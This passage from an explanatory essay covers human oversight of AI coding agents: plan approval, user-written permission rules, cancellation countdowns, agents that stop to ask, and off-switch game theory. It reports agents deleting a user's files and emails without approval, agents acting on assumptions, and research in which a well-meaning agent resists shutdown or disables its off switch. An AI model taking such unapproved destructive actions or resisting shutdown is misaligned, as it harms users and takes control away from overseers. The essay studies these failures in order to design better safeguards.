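One option is to have the user approve a plan before the agent starts. A single decision can then cover dozens of steps. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual requests, and a plan is also easier to correct because the agent hasn't done anything yet. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, describes planning with the agent as one of four kinds of oversight. Developers drafted plans with it, refined their instructions over several rounds, or wrote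 part of the solution themselves. This helped bring out requirements that an agent working alone often guessed wrong.

But as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a later command. A developer might sensibly approve "delete build files older than a year", and the agent might then write a command that deletes the user's home folder. Plan approval is best at catching a wrong goal or method, so the developer still needs an approval gate, or a way to undo the damage, for the few steps where a small mistake could be disastrous.

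### Rules that users write

Users can also set rules in advance. Before the simulated day began in Yan's experiment, a third group, 35 of the 113 participants, chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. They then supervised the same 18 actions as the other two groups.

| | Overreaching actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
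|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Approve what a model flags | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Write rules first | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least. After adjustment, they blocked about 20 percentage points less than those who had to approve each action (plausible range 8 to 32 points). The difference between them and the group with the model was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing the rules also took up most of the time they saved on prompts.

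The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, they had approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules had permitted only 15. They approved 67% of the overreaching requests they saw, compared with 40% among people who reviewed everything.

Yan's experiment can't explain this difference. Some of the rule writers joined later and weren't randomly assigned, but the results were similar without them. Participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control, which is some evidence against the possibility that people who had already written rules felt protected and relaxed.

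Many participants also contradicted their earlier judgments. Before the task, they judged examples of the agent's actions. When the agent later asked to take an overreaching action that they had said it should never take, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases. "Never" rules enforce people's earlier decisions, but they can be too broad. In this study, they blocked 31 overreaching actions and 11 that the task required.

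Narrower rules might work better. Yan suggests that software could detect when a user repeatedly approves messages to one person, offer a rule allowing further messages to that person, and keep asking about new recipients. The user would have to confirm the rule, which matters because they may have approved the earlier messages out of fatigue.

### Waiting before acting

For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel, followed by a chance to undo the action. A countdown can also help with some irreversible actions, because the user can cancel before the agent acts. For example, a sent email can't be recalled, but if the software holds it for ten minutes before sending, the user can still stop it.

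In the worked example, suppose a delay raised *n* from 0.3 to 0.8. The veto would then catch 72% of harmful actions, and its cost would fall from $15,100 to $6,100, not counting the delay itself. The delay adds little if the held action is the last step of a job or the agent can work on something else meanwhile. If every later step depends on the held action, the agent may lose as much time as it would under a gate.

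The 0.8 is invented, and Yan didn't test the countdown. The countdown wouldn't help a developer who was asleep, though the software could wait to start it until the developer was back at the screen. People could also tire of cancellation notices as they tire of prompts.

A countdown gives a person a veto only if the agent acts when time runs out. The system in *Right to History* (2026) instead treats a timeout as a rejection, as Claude Code's two-minute prompt does, so it is an approval gate with a deadline. If the person approves, the system checks the agent's permissions again, because they may have changed during the wait.

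### Agents that stop to ask

An agent can also decide when to consult someone. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped more often to offer the user a choice between approaches (about 35% of stops) than to seek approval or confirmation before an action (11%). Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

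A test from April 2026 suggests that agents often miss those moments. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and hid or made unclear three to five facts that the agent needed in each. A simulated human supplied a fact if the agent asked the right question. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three tries when it had all the facts, but 39% when it had to ask for the missing ones. On programming tasks, its score fell from 69% to 9%, and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell from 67% to 2%.

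The test is deliberately harsh, because an agent fails the whole task if it misses one fact. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but the errors are still informative. The GPT models rarely asked questions and acted on their own assumptions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro asked many badly aimed questions on the database tasks. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, which helped it solve more tasks, including in a field it hadn't trained on.

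Telling an agent how much harm a mistake would do may also help. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that models differ widely in how sure they need to be before they act alone, and that neither size nor design predicts this. Two models from the same family differed by 38 percentage points. When the researchers told the models how much harm a wrong action would do and how much trouble asking would cause, and gave them time to reason, the models' choices came close to the best possible. A developer could give a coding agent the figures behind the 1 in 500 threshold for deleting files, although the study tested only simple yes-or-no predictions.

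Questions from the agent can supplement a gate but can't replace it, because an agent that wrongly believes an action is safe has no reason to ask about it. An agent can also lose the instruction to ask. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails had lost its instructions to wait for her approval.

### When does an agent gain by deferring?

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a human decides whether to allow it. The robot wants what is best for the human but is unsure of U, the action's value to the human. If the human allows every good action and stops every bad one, the robot gains E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) by waiting, where E is the average over the values it considers possible. This gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the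 action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by asking. Suppose a coding agent believes that deleting some files has a 999 in 1,000 chance of saving $20 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing $10,000. Deleting them at once is worth $9.98 on average, and asking a perfect reviewer is worth $19.98. But if the reviewer refused 14% of requests at random and allowed the rest, asking would be worth only $8.58, and the agent would do better to act. The proof therefore assumes that the robot is uncertain and that the human's decisions are good enough to learn from.

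*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the idea to a long series of decisions. At each step the agent chooses to act or ask, while the human chooses to trust or oversee. The human can change the action only if the agent asks and the human oversees, so the human can't veto an agent that doesn't ask. Under the first theorem, if the agent gains by acting instead of asking, the human can't lose by it. This requires that a single shared measure tracks how each side's choices affect its own results, and that being asked never benefits the human in itself. The second theorem gives both sides the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. If any completely safe way of working together exists, then one exists that uses the least oversight, and neither side can reduce that oversight further on its own without making things unsafe. In an experiment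 with simulated tasks, a trained agent asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones. A second language model played the human.

Both results apply to agents that already want roughly what the human wants. Neither shows that current coding agents do, or that they will ask when they should. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the robot loses nothing by waiting and that the human's decision is its only source of information. If it had another source, it might disable the off switch, learn more and then decide. Overman and Bayati cite later work in which private information leads even a well-meaning agent to resist being switched off. Overman and Bayati treat their own assumptions as requirements for designers to meet, including a list of the unsafe actions in every situation. Such a list would be hard to write, since most of the out-of-scope actions in Yang and colleagues'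 tests broke rules that nobody had written down.
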